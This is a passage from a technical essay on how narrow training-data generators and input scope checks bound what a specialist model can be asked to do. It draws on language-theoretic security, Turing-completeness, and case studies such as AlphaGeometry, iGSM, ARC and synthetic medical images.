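Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied when a model begins to solve new tasks. Each task in their generator is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is also a list of eight numbers and

y = w · x + noise.

The model has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. During training, the generator used only M different values of w, drawn at random beforehand. Raventós and colleagues then tested the model on new values.

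They compared the model with two ideal methods. The first assumes that w is one of the M training tasks. It gives task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ · x)² / 2σ²),

where the sum runs over the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and predicts with the weighted average. No method does better on the training tasks. The other method is ridge regression, which assumes that w could be any list of numbers from the normal distribution that supplied the training tasks. It is the best possible method for new tasks.

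With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the first method and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made the model rely more on the tasks it had seen. Above that threshold, the extra examples brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally, even though the first method would have given a lower training error.

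The threshold grew slowly with the size of the problem. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

In this experiment, "outside the support" describes the task, not the prompt. Because the noise is normally distributed, an exact membership test on prompts would accept every prompt. If a check could somehow access w, it would accept only 32,768 lists of numbers, so its exclusion would be essentially 100 per cent. The model would still answer the rejected tasks about as well as the accepted ones.

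In linear regression, one short method solves every task. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how the result carries over to language, where nobody knows how to divide the training text into tasks and count them. Transfer was also much weaker for the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs. A developer therefore can't infer a general threshold from the regression experiment, or assume that a model trained on few tasks is safely below such a threshold.

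### What a scope check can bound

Let K be the set of inputs that a specialist answers correctly and T the set that its check accepts. Users who can only reach the specialist through the check get correct answers on K ∩ T. A's check rejects 7−5, so the deployed system never processes it, whatever the specialist has learned. The check doesn't change K, so anyone who obtains the specialist's weights can run it without the check and get correct answers on all of K.

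A's check is therefore enough to support the claim that the system does not answer subtractions, but not the claim that the model cannot subtract. To support the second claim, the developer would have to remove the check and test the specialist on the inputs the check normally rejects. The region bound applies to that test too, and a model that fails on 99 per cent of a set of subtractions may still answer every subtraction of a particular kind.

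A model trained only on sums is less likely to be good at subtraction, but how much less likely has to be measured. The answer can also change after release, because someone who has the weights can train the model further.

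## Ways to limit what a generator can produce

A developer whose scope check accepts too much can narrow the generator, accept only part of what it produces, or change how users submit their inputs. Most of these options reduce coverage, and each fails for some tasks.

### The weakest language that does the job

Computer security researchers have long argued for keeping input languages simple. In language-theoretic security, they treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language and its input-handling code as a recogniser for that language. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) traces many security holes to input languages that are too complex to recognise reliably. It advises developers to use a parser that is strong enough for the input language "but no stronger", and to design formats that need only a weak parser. For a training-data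 generator, this means using a regular grammar if one can express the task, a context-free grammar if not, and a program only if neither grammar can.

Their other principle is that two programs that exchange messages must interpret them in the same way. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, give an example from the certificates used to verify a website's identity. An attacker requests a certificate for a name that consists of a bank's address followed by a null character and the attacker's own domain. Some software reads the whole name and finds that it belongs to the attacker's domain, but some browsers stopped at the null character and accepted the certificate as the bank's.

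A scope check can fail in the same way. Suppose the check for generator A stops reading at a null character, but the specialist's code doesn't. A user could then send 37+58, a null character and −12. The check would read only 37+58 and accept the input, but the specialist would also receive the −12. The simplest remedy is to parse the input once and give the specialist only the parsed result.

A developer may also want proof that two versions of a check accept the same strings, for example after rewriting one to run faster. For regular languages this is easy. The developer runs the two automata side by side on the same symbols. If they have m and n states, they can reach at most m × n pairs of states. The automata accept the same strings if no reachable pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one.

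An algorithm also exists for deciding equivalence between deterministic context-free languages, which a parser with a stack can read from left to right without guessing, but none exists for context-free grammars in general. Not every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic, although Sassaman and colleagues write that it is. For example, strings of zeros and ones that read the same backwards have an unambiguous grammar, but a left-to-right parser would have to guess where the middle is. A developer who relies on the equivalence result should therefore confirm that the grammar is deterministic.

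*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), written for the World Wide Web Consortium, makes a similar recommendation, but its goal is to let people reuse published information. Many programs can average or plot weather data in a table, but if a program displays the data, usually the only way to find out what it shows is to run it. The paper also warns that people who choose too weak a language often add clumsy workarounds that bring the complexity back. It suggests naming limited subsets of a language, such as JSON, a part of JavaScript that can describe data but can't compute anything. Scenic takes the same approach by excluding arbitrary Python from membership queries.

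Limiting a generator this way rules out some tasks. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a message language for software agents that stays deterministic context-free even when agents add new vocabulary. Its templates can't add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum over other fields or confirm that a reply refers to an earlier message, so agents have to do these things in ordinary code. A generator of invoices with correct totals would similarly need a grammar for the layout and a short calculation for the total. Its check can parse the layout first and then redo the calculation.

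A weak language makes membership easy to decide, but it doesn't make the support small. For example, the set of all strings over the 16 symbols is a regular language that a single-state automaton recognises. Because the automaton accepts every such string, it is as vacuous a check as C's.

### Small additions with large effects

A seemingly minor improvement can make a simple language Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation. *I accidentally wrote a Turing-complete parsing library* (2021) describes how this happened to lexy, a C++ library for writing parsers. Its developer had added counters so that a grammar could require, say, equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. At first, each counter worked only inside the rule that created it. A later reorganisation of the code made counters available to the rules which that rule called, including recursive ones.

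That was nearly enough for general computation. A language that can add to a counter, subtract from it and repeat steps until a counter reaches zero can compute anything, given enough counters of unlimited size. The developer wrote a grammar that runs such programs while parsing them, including one that tests for prime numbers. The grammar also needed one custom rule, which sends the parser back to the start of a loop to read it again.

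Spreadsheets became Turing-complete more deliberately. Microsoft Research says Excel's formula language did so with LAMBDA, a feature announced in December 2020 that lets users define functions, including functions that call themselves. Sassaman and colleagues also note that the web-page languages HTML5 and CSS3 can together run Rule 110, a cellular automaton capable of any computation.

With the new feature, lexy and Excel each had both unlimited memory and repetition that depends on what the memory holds. A developer who extends a generator's language can check for that combination. Counters with a fixed maximum and loops that always run a fixed number of times do not create it.

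The effect of a new language feature on a scope check depends on what the generator outputs. The database language SQL, for example, gained a clause for recursive queries. A program can still parse these queries, but no algorithm can predict in every case what they will do. A check can therefore stay fast if the generator outputs the text of queries, but membership may become undecidable if it runs them and outputs their results. Sassaman and colleagues conflate parsing with prediction when they say that SQL was context-free until it gained this clause and that validating it then became undecidable.

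Arithmetic has a similar boundary. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a list of accidental cases, includes whole-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication, and contrasts it with Presburger arithmetic, which leaves out multiplication. A generator may draw hidden whole numbers and impose requirements on them. An algorithm can always determine whether suitable values exist if the requirements only add and compare the hidden numbers, but no algorithm can do so in every case if the requirements can also multiply them together. This does not affect Generator B, because its check reads the multiplication signs without solving for anything.

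### Caps on size, depth and running time

A developer who can't avoid a powerful language can limit the length of its programs. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, and each prints at most one string. With L = 100, these programs can print fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of 200 bits, a fraction below 2⁻⁹⁹. An exact check on 200-bit strings would therefore exclude more than 99 bits in any programming language, even without a time limit.

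The figure is misleading for the same reason as other counts of random strings. Each of the 16 symbols takes four bits, so 200 bits correspond to 50 symbols, and people mostly send shorter inputs. If the instruction "print the following text" takes 20 bits, the remaining 80 bits can hold any 20 symbols. The capped generator can then print every string of up to 20 symbols, including 7−5, 12×(4−7) and ))==(, so the check excludes none of them.

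The check has the opposite problem with long inputs. It would accept 50 sevens in a row but reject nearly all sums of two 24-digit numbers, even if users needed them. There are 10⁴⁸ such sums, or about 2¹⁵⁹, and fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs to print them.

The check is also very hard to compute. Trying all 2¹⁰¹ programs is as infeasible as trying every 100-bit seed, and there is probably no much better method. A program of n + c bits, for some constant c, can contain n random bits and the code of a pseudorandom generator that stretches them to 2n bits. With the cap at L = n + c and a long enough time limit, the support therefore includes everything the pseudorandom generator can produce, but less than a fraction 2^(c+1−n) of all strings of 2n bits. An efficient exact check could then distinguish the pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings, which is impossible if the pseudorandom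 generator is secure.

Caps are much more useful in a grammar. If bracketed arithmetic may nest at most three deep, the language becomes regular, because a finite automaton only has to track how many brackets are open, from zero to three. This makes the check simpler, but the generator can no longer produce deeper expressions.

O'Connor uses caps to limit the resources a message can consume. Agents can define new message types as templates that expand into basic messages, but templates can nest at most 64 levels deep, expand to at most 8,192 characters, and take at most one second to verify. Templates also can't refer to themselves, directly or through each other. Otherwise, a template called "bomb" that expanded into two bombs could grow forever. These limits bound the work but leave plenty of room for content. Even with only 16 symbols, there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ strings of 8,192 characters.

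When a time limit helps define the support, a limit in steps gives the same result on every computer. With a limit in seconds, the same input could pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow or busy one. O'Connor's formal model counts steps, and the working implementation adds a clock as a second safeguard.

### Forms instead of text

A check has to reconstruct the generator's choices because users normally supply only the finished input. The developer can instead ask users for the choices. For generator A, a form could have two boxes for numbers. The developer's software confirms that each box contains only digits, then uses the generator's own code to write the sum. The result is in A's support by construction, and users cannot ask for 7−5.

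Having users enter the generator's choices in a form removes the membership problem, even for generators that are hard to run backwards, because the entries replace the seed. The form only has to check that the generator could have drawn each value. For the scene with a second car ahead of the camera car, it would accept any distance from 4 to 10 metres. Where one choice limits another, as in a search tree, the permitted range has to change as the user fills in the form.

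A similar idea protects databases. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) discusses attacks in which a website pastes a user's text into a database command and the text contains another command. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the command's structure in advance and the user's text can only fill marked places.

The form for A would have the same weakness if it joined the text from its boxes exactly as typed. A user could type 58−12 into the second box, and the specialist would receive 37+58−12. The software should convert each entry into a number and build the expression from those numbers. It should do this on the developer's server, because a user can bypass a form that runs only in their browser.

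Poll recommends using a programming language's types to keep different kinds of data apart. A developer could define a "checked sum" type that only the form's code can create, and write the specialist's program to accept nothing else. If a colleague later adds another route to the specialist and forgets the check, the program won't compile.

Free text brings the original problem back. Poll warns that a text parameter often introduces a new language with more expressive power than anyone needs. A 100-character notes field with 100 possible characters in each place allows 100¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 664 bits, while a menu of 50 options adds fewer than six bits. If the specialist also processes the notes, the rest of the form hardly limits what a user can send.

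A form also works only if the user knows the generator's choices. Someone who wants to add two numbers knows the numbers. But if a generator multiplies two primes and the specialist's task is to factor the product, the user would have to enter the primes on the form, and a user who knew them would not need the specialist. Photographs and existing documents also have to be converted into entries on the form. If a learned model does the conversion, its errors limit the protection, as they did for the driving scenes.

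### Many narrow generators

One expressive generator often covers combinations that nobody needs. A developer can replace it with several narrow ones and accept an input if any of their checks accepts it. If the checks are exact, the combined check is only slightly weaker than the check for a single narrow generator, by at most log₂ m bits for m generators of similar size, as calculated earlier.

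Combining approximate checks is riskier because their errors can add up. Suppose each of 50 checks wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of the reference set. If they all wrongly accept the same items, the combined check also wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. If their errors never overlap, it is 5 per cent.

To guarantee a combined rate of 0.1 per cent from the individual rates alone, each check would need a rate of 0.002 per cent or less. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 150,000 test inputs with no false acceptances. Testing the combined check directly takes only about 3,000 for a bound of 0.1 per cent. Whenever the developer adds another generator to the set, they have to repeat that test, or test the new part separately and add the two bounds.

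Users could also name the task they want, so that only one check runs. The error rate for a single honest request is then 0.1 per cent. But an attacker can try the same input under all 50 task names, which brings the rate back to as much as 5 per cent.

Unique names also keep O'Connor's language deterministic. The union of two deterministic context-free languages may not be deterministic. For example, one generator might write some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and another might write twice as many b's as a's. A parser that reads once from left to right must decide, when it reaches the first b, whether to match one b or two with each a. A unique name at the start shows which rule applies. O'Connor gives a machine-checked proof that the language stays deterministic however many uniquely named vocabularies an agent adds. A developer who only needs to know whether a string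 belongs to the union can do without names by running the two parsers in turn. This takes longer, but membership stays easy to decide.

The developer can train one specialist on all the generators or a separate specialist on each. Separate models keep abilities apart, but they lose the help that one task can give another, and that help can be decisive, as in the odd-or-even task. They also don't stop users from combining answers, because the checks only limit each request separately. Suppose one specialist subtracts and another multiplies. Both checks reject 12×(4−7), but a user can ask for 7−4, then for 12×3, and put a minus sign in front of the result.

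### Training on more than the check accepts

The accepted set doesn't have to match the generator's support. A developer can train a specialist on everything B produces and keep A's check, so the exclusion and coverage are still A's.

Sassaman and colleagues describe a database tool, Dejector, that works on this principle. The database accepts all of SQL, but a particular website needs only a few kinds of query. Dejector starts with the SQL grammar and removes every rule and option that a set of known-good queries doesn't use. It then builds a parser from the remaining grammar and rejects any query that doesn't fit it.

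Applied to B, the method could start from two known-good inputs, 37+58 and 2+3+4. B's grammar has a rule that an operator is +, − or ×. Neither example uses − or ×, so the method removes them, and the new check accepts only sums. If the grammar has a repeatable rule for extending an expression by one number, the check would also accept a sum of 100 numbers, because 2+3+4 uses that rule. To prevent this, the developer would need to cap how many numbers an expression can contain.

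Dejector takes its grammar from the database, PostgreSQL, so that both parse queries the same way, but it has to match the exact version of PostgreSQL's parser. Sassaman and colleagues criticise other validators for using finite automata, which cannot handle SQL's arbitrarily nested brackets, or for using a different version of SQL from the database's.

A developer who narrows a check in this way will often want proof that it accepts nothing outside the training support. No algorithm can decide in general whether one deterministic context-free language lies inside another. But if the accepted set is regular, an algorithm can always decide whether it lies inside the support, even when the generator produces nested brackets. This is a good reason to keep the narrow check regular even when the generator can't be regular.

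The specialist still needs enough training examples of the kind of input it will receive. Only a sixth of B's outputs are sums of two numbers, so the developer should also test the specialist on fresh samples from A.

Separating the two sets therefore eases the trade-off for rejecting inputs, but it doesn't limit what the model learns. Training on B includes subtractions with their correct answers and rewards the model for getting them right. The check then stops users from reaching an ability that the developer trained into the model, but it doesn't stop anyone who has the weights.

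If the purpose is to limit the model, the developer has to narrow the training data and accept slower learning. The model still needs testing, since models can succeed on inputs their generator could not produce. A compromise is to choose extra training tasks that teach harmless skills. Training first on cellular automata helped some models learn language, and an unwanted skill at predicting grids of cells is probably harmless. Some other tasks that might speed up learning may teach harmful skills.

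### Generator B, redesigned

Suppose users need sums and nothing else. The developer takes 1,000 needed requests and sorts them by size:

- 960 have two to five numbers, none longer than six digits;
- 30 include a longer number;
- 10 have more than five numbers, all within six digits.

The reference set contains equal shares of subtractions, multiplications, bracketed expressions and lists of 16-digit card numbers joined by plus signs, which people sometimes paste in by accident. B can produce all the needed sums, so its coverage is 100 per cent. It can also produce everything in the reference set except the bracketed expressions, so its exclusion is only 25 per cent.

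Removing the minus and multiplication signs raises exclusion to 75 per cent at no cost in coverage. The card numbers remain. They have exactly the same form as a sum of two long numbers, so no rule about symbols or structure can separate them from the long sums that some users need. The developer has to choose, and sets a cap of six digits. A second cap, of five numbers, keeps the form short. The redesigned generator works as follows:

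1. Choose how many numbers to write, from two to five, with equal probability.
2. For each number, choose a length from one to six digits, with equal probability.
3. Draw each digit at random and join the numbers with plus signs.

The check rejects an input that contains anything other than digits and plus signs. It splits every other input at the plus signs and accepts it if this gives two to five pieces, each one to six digits long.

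| Version | Coverage | Exclusion | Bits excluded at 20 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100% | 25% | 7.9 |
| Plus signs only | 100% | 75% | 11.6 |
| Plus signs only, with both caps | 96% | 100% | 16.0 |

The last step lowers coverage by four percentage points and raises exclusion by 25. The limit on digits, which keeps out the card numbers, accounts for three of the four points of lost coverage. The limit on how many numbers a sum may have accounts for the other. The developer could recover that point by offering a longer form, which would not accept anything in the reference set.

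The new probabilities also improve training on the hardest sums. Under B, a sum of five six-digit numbers appears about once in 1.4 trillion examples, so a training run would almost certainly contain none. In the redesigned generator, it appears about once in 31,000. So if the new check accepts a sum of that size, the specialist has probably been trained on others like it.

The exclusion figure still applies only to the reference set. For example, a card number pasted as four groups of four digits joined by plus signs would get past the check.

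## Which useful tasks fit a narrow generator

Sums are easy to describe, which is why a short generator and a short check were enough to redesign B. Most useful tasks are harder to describe. A developer can apply five tests to judge in advance whether a narrow generator would suit a task:

1. **The inputs have a formal definition.** A program can decide whether something is an input for the task at all, as it can for 37+58.
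2. **The generator can produce correct answers cheaply.** For some hard problems, no fast generator can supply every input with its answer.
3. **Real inputs translate reliably into the generator's terms.** If people supply photographs or prose, something has to convert them, and it will make mistakes.
4. **The range of inputs stays stable over time.** Otherwise the developer has to keep extending the generator.
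5. **Users cannot express unwanted neighbouring tasks.** A table of numbers has a perfectly formal definition, but a table generator with unbounded noise accepts every table.

Exclusion will be low if the inputs have no formal definition or if the definition includes neighbouring tasks. Unreliable translation and changing inputs lower coverage. Without answers that are easy to produce, the developer has nothing to train on.

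Adding two numbers passes all five tests, but a calculator already does it. A specialist is worth training only if the answer is easy for the generator to produce but hard for the user to find. Integration qualifies if the generator starts with the answer and differentiates it to get the problem.

### Board games and Sudoku

A Sudoku generator can fill a grid correctly, remove some digits, and keep the result if it has only one solution. Each of the 81 cells is blank or holds one of nine digits, so there are 10⁸¹ possible grids, or about 2²⁶⁹. About 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids obey the rules, and there are 2⁸¹ ways to choose which digits to remove from each. This means the generator can produce at most about 2¹⁵³ puzzles, so an exact check excludes at least 115 bits.

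Sudoku passes every test for fitting a narrow generator. The scope check has to confirm that a puzzle has exactly one solution, which an ordinary solver can do in a fraction of a second. But the same solver that makes this check easy also finds the solution, so nobody needs a specialist model to solve Sudoku.

Go is a better task for a learned model. Its rules are short and a program can easily score a finished game, but nobody knows a fast way to find the best move. The rules rarely change, and a player's software already records each position in a format that a scope check can read.

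About 1.2 per cent of the ways to arrange black stones, white stones and empty points on a full-sized Go board are legal positions. A legality check therefore excludes only 6.4 bits, less than B's check does at 20 symbols. This figure understates how narrow the task is, because the reference set contains only arrangements of stones. The input format already excludes requests for a translation or a recipe before the check runs.

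Passing the tests says little about accuracy. The opponents that beat KataGo used only legal moves.

### Olympiad geometry

AlphaGeometry, a system from Google DeepMind, proves theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. It accepts problems only in its own formal language, with statements such as "these two lines are parallel" and "these four points lie on one circle". A symbolic engine deduces what follows from the statements, and when these deductions don't prove the theorem, a language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram.

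Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, describe how the generator makes its training data:

1. Draw a random diagram.
2. Use the symbolic engine to deduce every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, trace back through the deductions to find the premises and points that the proof needs.
4. Separate the points that the theorem mentions from the extra points that only the proof uses.

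The generator draws the extra points before it derives the theorem, so each theorem comes with the points that help prove it. A person who has only the theorem must find those points, which is often the hard part. AlphaGeometry2, trained on about 300 million such theorems, solved 42 of the 50 formal problems that the researchers made from the IMO's geometry questions of 2000 to 2024. Its symbolic engine alone solved 16.

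#### What the language can state

The original AlphaGeometry language has nine kinds of statement and can express 66 per cent of those problems, or 33 of the 50. The AlphaGeometry2 language can express 88 per cent, or 44. Chervonyi and colleagues added:

- questions that ask for the size of an angle or ratio, where the old language could only ask for a proof;
- linear equations between angles or between distances;
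- problems about the path of a moving point, line or circle;
- points defined by three or more conditions at once.

The additional conditions made diagrams harder to draw. If a point only has to lie on two known lines, a program can place it where they cross. A third condition may hold only for certain triangles, so the program has to search for a triangle and a point that together meet all three conditions. Chervonyi and colleagues' search found diagrams for 43 of the 44 problems.

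The remaining 12 per cent involve solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. A developer could add these too, but problems with an unspecified number of points would need statements about every member of a set, which are much harder to reason about than statements about named points.

The extension probably let in few tasks outside geometry. The IMO set 150 problems in those 25 years, of which 45 were geometry, and a user could state hardly any of the other 105 in either version of the language. A determined user could encode some algebra as a diagram, since geometric constructions can add and multiply lengths, but would have to work out the encoding first.

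A parser can quickly check whether a problem is in the language. It will also accept false theorems, although the generator outputs only facts that its engine has proved. This does little harm because AlphaGeometry2 returns a proof only if the engine has verified every step.

#### From English to the formal language

People wrote the formal versions of the problems used in the main results. Chervonyi and colleagues also tried to automate the translation with Gemini, a general language model. They gave it several dozen examples, then asked it to translate each problem five times and combine the attempts. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language can express.

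Coverage is therefore 33 of 50 problems, or 66 per cent, when measured from the English text. Automatic translation loses as many problems as the larger language gained. A wrong translation can also pass the check, as when a converter turned a subtraction into 37+58.

#### When the language becomes the limit

Once solvers are strong enough, which problems they can solve depends on which ones can be stated in their language. Of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 did not solve, six were outside its language. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later system, InternGeometry, solved the other two, for a total of 44. Most of the remaining problems need calculations that can't be expressed in the symbolic engines of such systems.

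InternGeometry, an agent built on a large language model, used only about 13,000 training examples, 0.004 per cent as many as AlphaGeometry2. This also raises the question of how much specialised training data the task requires. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that even adding points at random solved 25 of 30 IMO problems, as many as the first AlphaGeometry, while a heuristic method solved 28. All 30 problems can be stated in the original language, so these scores do not measure coverage.

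Geometry still fits a narrow generator better than most useful tasks do, because its formal language can express almost nothing else, whichever solver is used.

### Grade-school mathematics

Word problems for children look simpler than olympiad geometry, but they are much harder to define. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a generator of such problems called iGSM. It works as follows:

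1. Choose one of four lists of categories, such as schools, classrooms and backpacks. Each list has four levels, with 100 items on each level.
2. Choose which items appear in the problem and which can contain which.
3. Decide at random how each quantity depends on others, without circular definitions.
4. Write one sentence for each quantity from a fixed template, and shuffle the sentences.
5. Ask for one of the quantities.

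A typical sentence is "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17." Some quantities, such as the total number of backpacks in a school, never appear in the text, so the model must work them out from the categories. The larger version of the generator can produce at least 90 trillion solution patterns, not counting differences in numbers and names. A small language model trained from scratch on this data correctly answered 99 per cent of new problems of the same kind.

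A scope check for iGSM can match each sentence to a template, look up the names and confirm that no definition is circular, all with little computation. But once the check has recovered how the quantities depend on one another, a short program can calculate the answer. Like Sudoku, iGSM is useful for studying models, but solving its problems doesn't require a model.

#### Problems that people write

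GSM8K, a standard collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems, has more ordinary wording. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money she needs. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The task is to find how much more she needs, which is $5.

The arithmetic is easier than in many iGSM problems, but the reader must know that a gift increases Betty's savings and that she can spend those savings on the wallet. Ye and colleagues removed this kind of common sense from iGSM. They also replaced ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic modulo 23, in which 21 + 18 = 16, to study reasoning rather than calculation with large numbers.

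An exact scope check for iGSM would reject Betty's problem at the first sentence, and very probably every other problem in GSM8K. iGSM's 90 trillion patterns vary the logical structure of problems, but real problems also vary in wording and subject. Even if a teacher rewrote a problem to fit the templates, a model trained on iGSM might answer 16 instead of 39, because iGSM does arithmetic modulo 23.

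#### Templates and general models

A developer can get closer to real problems by turning them into templates. *LPDS* (2026) describes GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems, about 1.2 per cent of the collection, into 100 templates with blanks for names and numbers.

*Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes a larger set, TemplateGSM, with about 7.47 million problems made by filling in 7,473 templates that GPT-4 wrote. A check that accepts any of these templates is at most 13 bits weaker than a check for one template with as many fillings as each of them has, so exclusion remains high. Coverage is harder to achieve. For example, one template describes a person who sells some items in April and then more in May. A problem that mentions May first doesn't fit it, although the sum is the same.

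At the other extreme, a developer can ask a general language model to write the problems. *TinyGSM* (2023) did this and reports that a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5 per cent on GSM8K. That is much better coverage than any set of templates here is likely to give. But a general language model can generate any text, so an exact check rejects nothing unless the developer truncates the model's sampling and limits its prompts.

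A formal language for meaning might combine the two advantages. Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues (2023), in *World Models for Math Story Problems*, developed MathWorld, which describes a story as a graph of who has what. Four relations connect the quantities:

- a transfer, such as spending money;
- a rate, such as the price of one toy;
- a comparison, such as "twice as old";
- a whole made up of parts.

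MathWorld can't express negation, inequalities or comparisons between two transfers, but Opedal and colleagues found that it covers many GSM8K problems in principle. Translating the text into graphs was harder, and the people they hired could not reliably annotate GSM8K problems. Two annotators produced identical graphs for only 61 of 125 simpler problems, although their graphs had the same shape and relations for 107. Translations by Codex, a language model for code, led to the right answer on about a third of the problems in the easiest test set. Newer models would probably do much better, but a developer would still have to measure their errors on out-of-scope requests.

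#### What a formal definition adds to the answers

The iGSM generator specifies how every quantity depends on the others, so software can check a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers |
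|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% |
| 20 | 83.3% |
| 21 | 77.8% |
| 22 | 67.8% |
| 23 | 58.0% |

A scope check that counts operations would reject every problem with more than 15 of them. This would prevent many wrong answers, but at every length in the table it would block more right answers than wrong ones.

On problems with 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of these derivations had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues could detect this because the generator had recorded the right quantities. Betty's problem has no such record, so someone would have to write one before software could make the same check.

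### ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Neural-guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* (2021) notes that people designed each task by hand so that nobody could reverse engineer a program that had generated the tasks.

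*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents a generator for each of the corpus's 400 public training tasks. Half of the generators have 40 lines of Python or fewer, and each can produce at least 10,000 different examples. Hodel also wrote a verifier for each task, a program that turns any valid input grid into the correct output grid.

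A simple scope check runs all 400 verifiers on the grids in a submitted puzzle and accepts the puzzle if one verifier reproduces every "after" grid. With 400 generators of similar size, the check is at most 8.6 bits weaker than a check for one task.

This check can err in both directions. Hodel says a generator may be unable to produce every example its verifier accepts, and that some generators leave out unusual but valid examples to keep the code simple and fast. For 11 of the 400 tasks, he either changed the rule slightly, found a mistake in the original examples, or wrote a verifier that fails on one of the original examples. The other 389 verifiers reproduce all the original examples, so the check would accept about 97 per cent of the known tasks.

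#### New puzzles

ARC is meant to test how well a solver handles tasks it has not seen, but the scope check accepts almost none of them. Suppose one known task mirrors a grid and another recolours its largest shape. A puzzle that requires both matches neither verifier, so the check rejects it even if the specialist could solve it.

Hodel distinguishes between solving new examples of a known task and solving new tasks, and calls the second ability much more relevant. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) studies the first. It fine-tuned a separate model for each of 302 tasks, using 400 examples per task from Hodel's generators, and tested each model on further examples of its own task. A developer could put an exact scope check in front of each model, but none of the models would be meant for new tasks.

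Adding a generator for that task doesn't help the user who first submits it, because the developer has to solve the puzzle, by finding its rule, before writing the generator.

A generator that draws arbitrary Python programs would include every possible rule but, like C, it could also produce any set of grids, so its exact check would rule nothing out.

A limited language for changing grids is a possible compromise. Hodel's verifiers use such a language, and half of them need at most 18 operations. A language with 100 operations would allow 10³⁶ sequences of 18, compared with 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a 30 × 30 grid with ten colours. Even counting the different ways to apply each operation, most random grids would fail the check. However, accepting a puzzle requires finding a short program that fits its examples. That program usually solves the puzzle too, so running the check usually means doing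 the task the specialist was meant to do.

### Images in fields with little data

A developer with few real images may hope to generate more. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested this on photographs of injuries simulated with medical manikins and actors in make-up. They had only 362 usable images of 211 subjects, and four hours of preparation and photography typically yielded 8 to 16 more photographs.

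One study expanded its training set to 2,000 images per class in different ways and trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of injury. Seven methods used learned image generators. The main comparison was AugMix, which randomly alters existing photographs without changing their labels. None of the learned generators consistently did better than AugMix across the five tasks.

Results varied widely even for one generator. With images from OpenAI's image model, the classifier's average recall (the share of each class it recognised) was 82.5 per cent for severe bleeding but 47.0 per cent for torso injuries, where guessing would give 50. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model drew exaggerated wounds, which were easy to recognise. They also chose about 50 of the best images from each of several generators and used them to test classifiers trained on real photographs altered by AugMix. Recall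 was between 11 and 45 per cent higher on the synthetic images than on comparable real ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment with images of welds, for which they had more data. Average recall was 80.5 per cent with AugMix and at most 77.8 per cent with a learned generator.

Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to what they tested. Both tasks depend mainly on how things look, they used typical settings instead of tuning every method, and each injury task had a single train/test split of the images. Better generators or more careful tuning could change the results.

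The choice of generator can also make a scope check too strict or too loose. AugMix has a short program, but it produces only altered versions of stored photographs, so an exact check would reject nearly every new patient's photograph. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image, can have such a wide range of possible outputs that the check accepts any image, even though most of the images it generates are simpler than real cases. The check would then accept a difficult photograph although the specialist model had trained on few like it.

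A hand-built simulator is more promising if the developer knows what varies. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on computer-rendered images recognised real ones, because the programmers had deliberately varied lighting, texture and pose. Even then, the check would need a description of each photograph, as it did for driving scenes, and a learned model would have to provide it.

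### Writing, coding and general assistance

Requests to a general assistant fail most of the tests. They have no formal definition beyond being text, many have no single correct answer, and people keep thinking of new requests.

Developers who need training data for such requests often turn to general models. In mid-2024, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 experts in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States, for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). Practitioners used models to generate data at nearly every stage of development, including specialised material such as legal documents and medical records.

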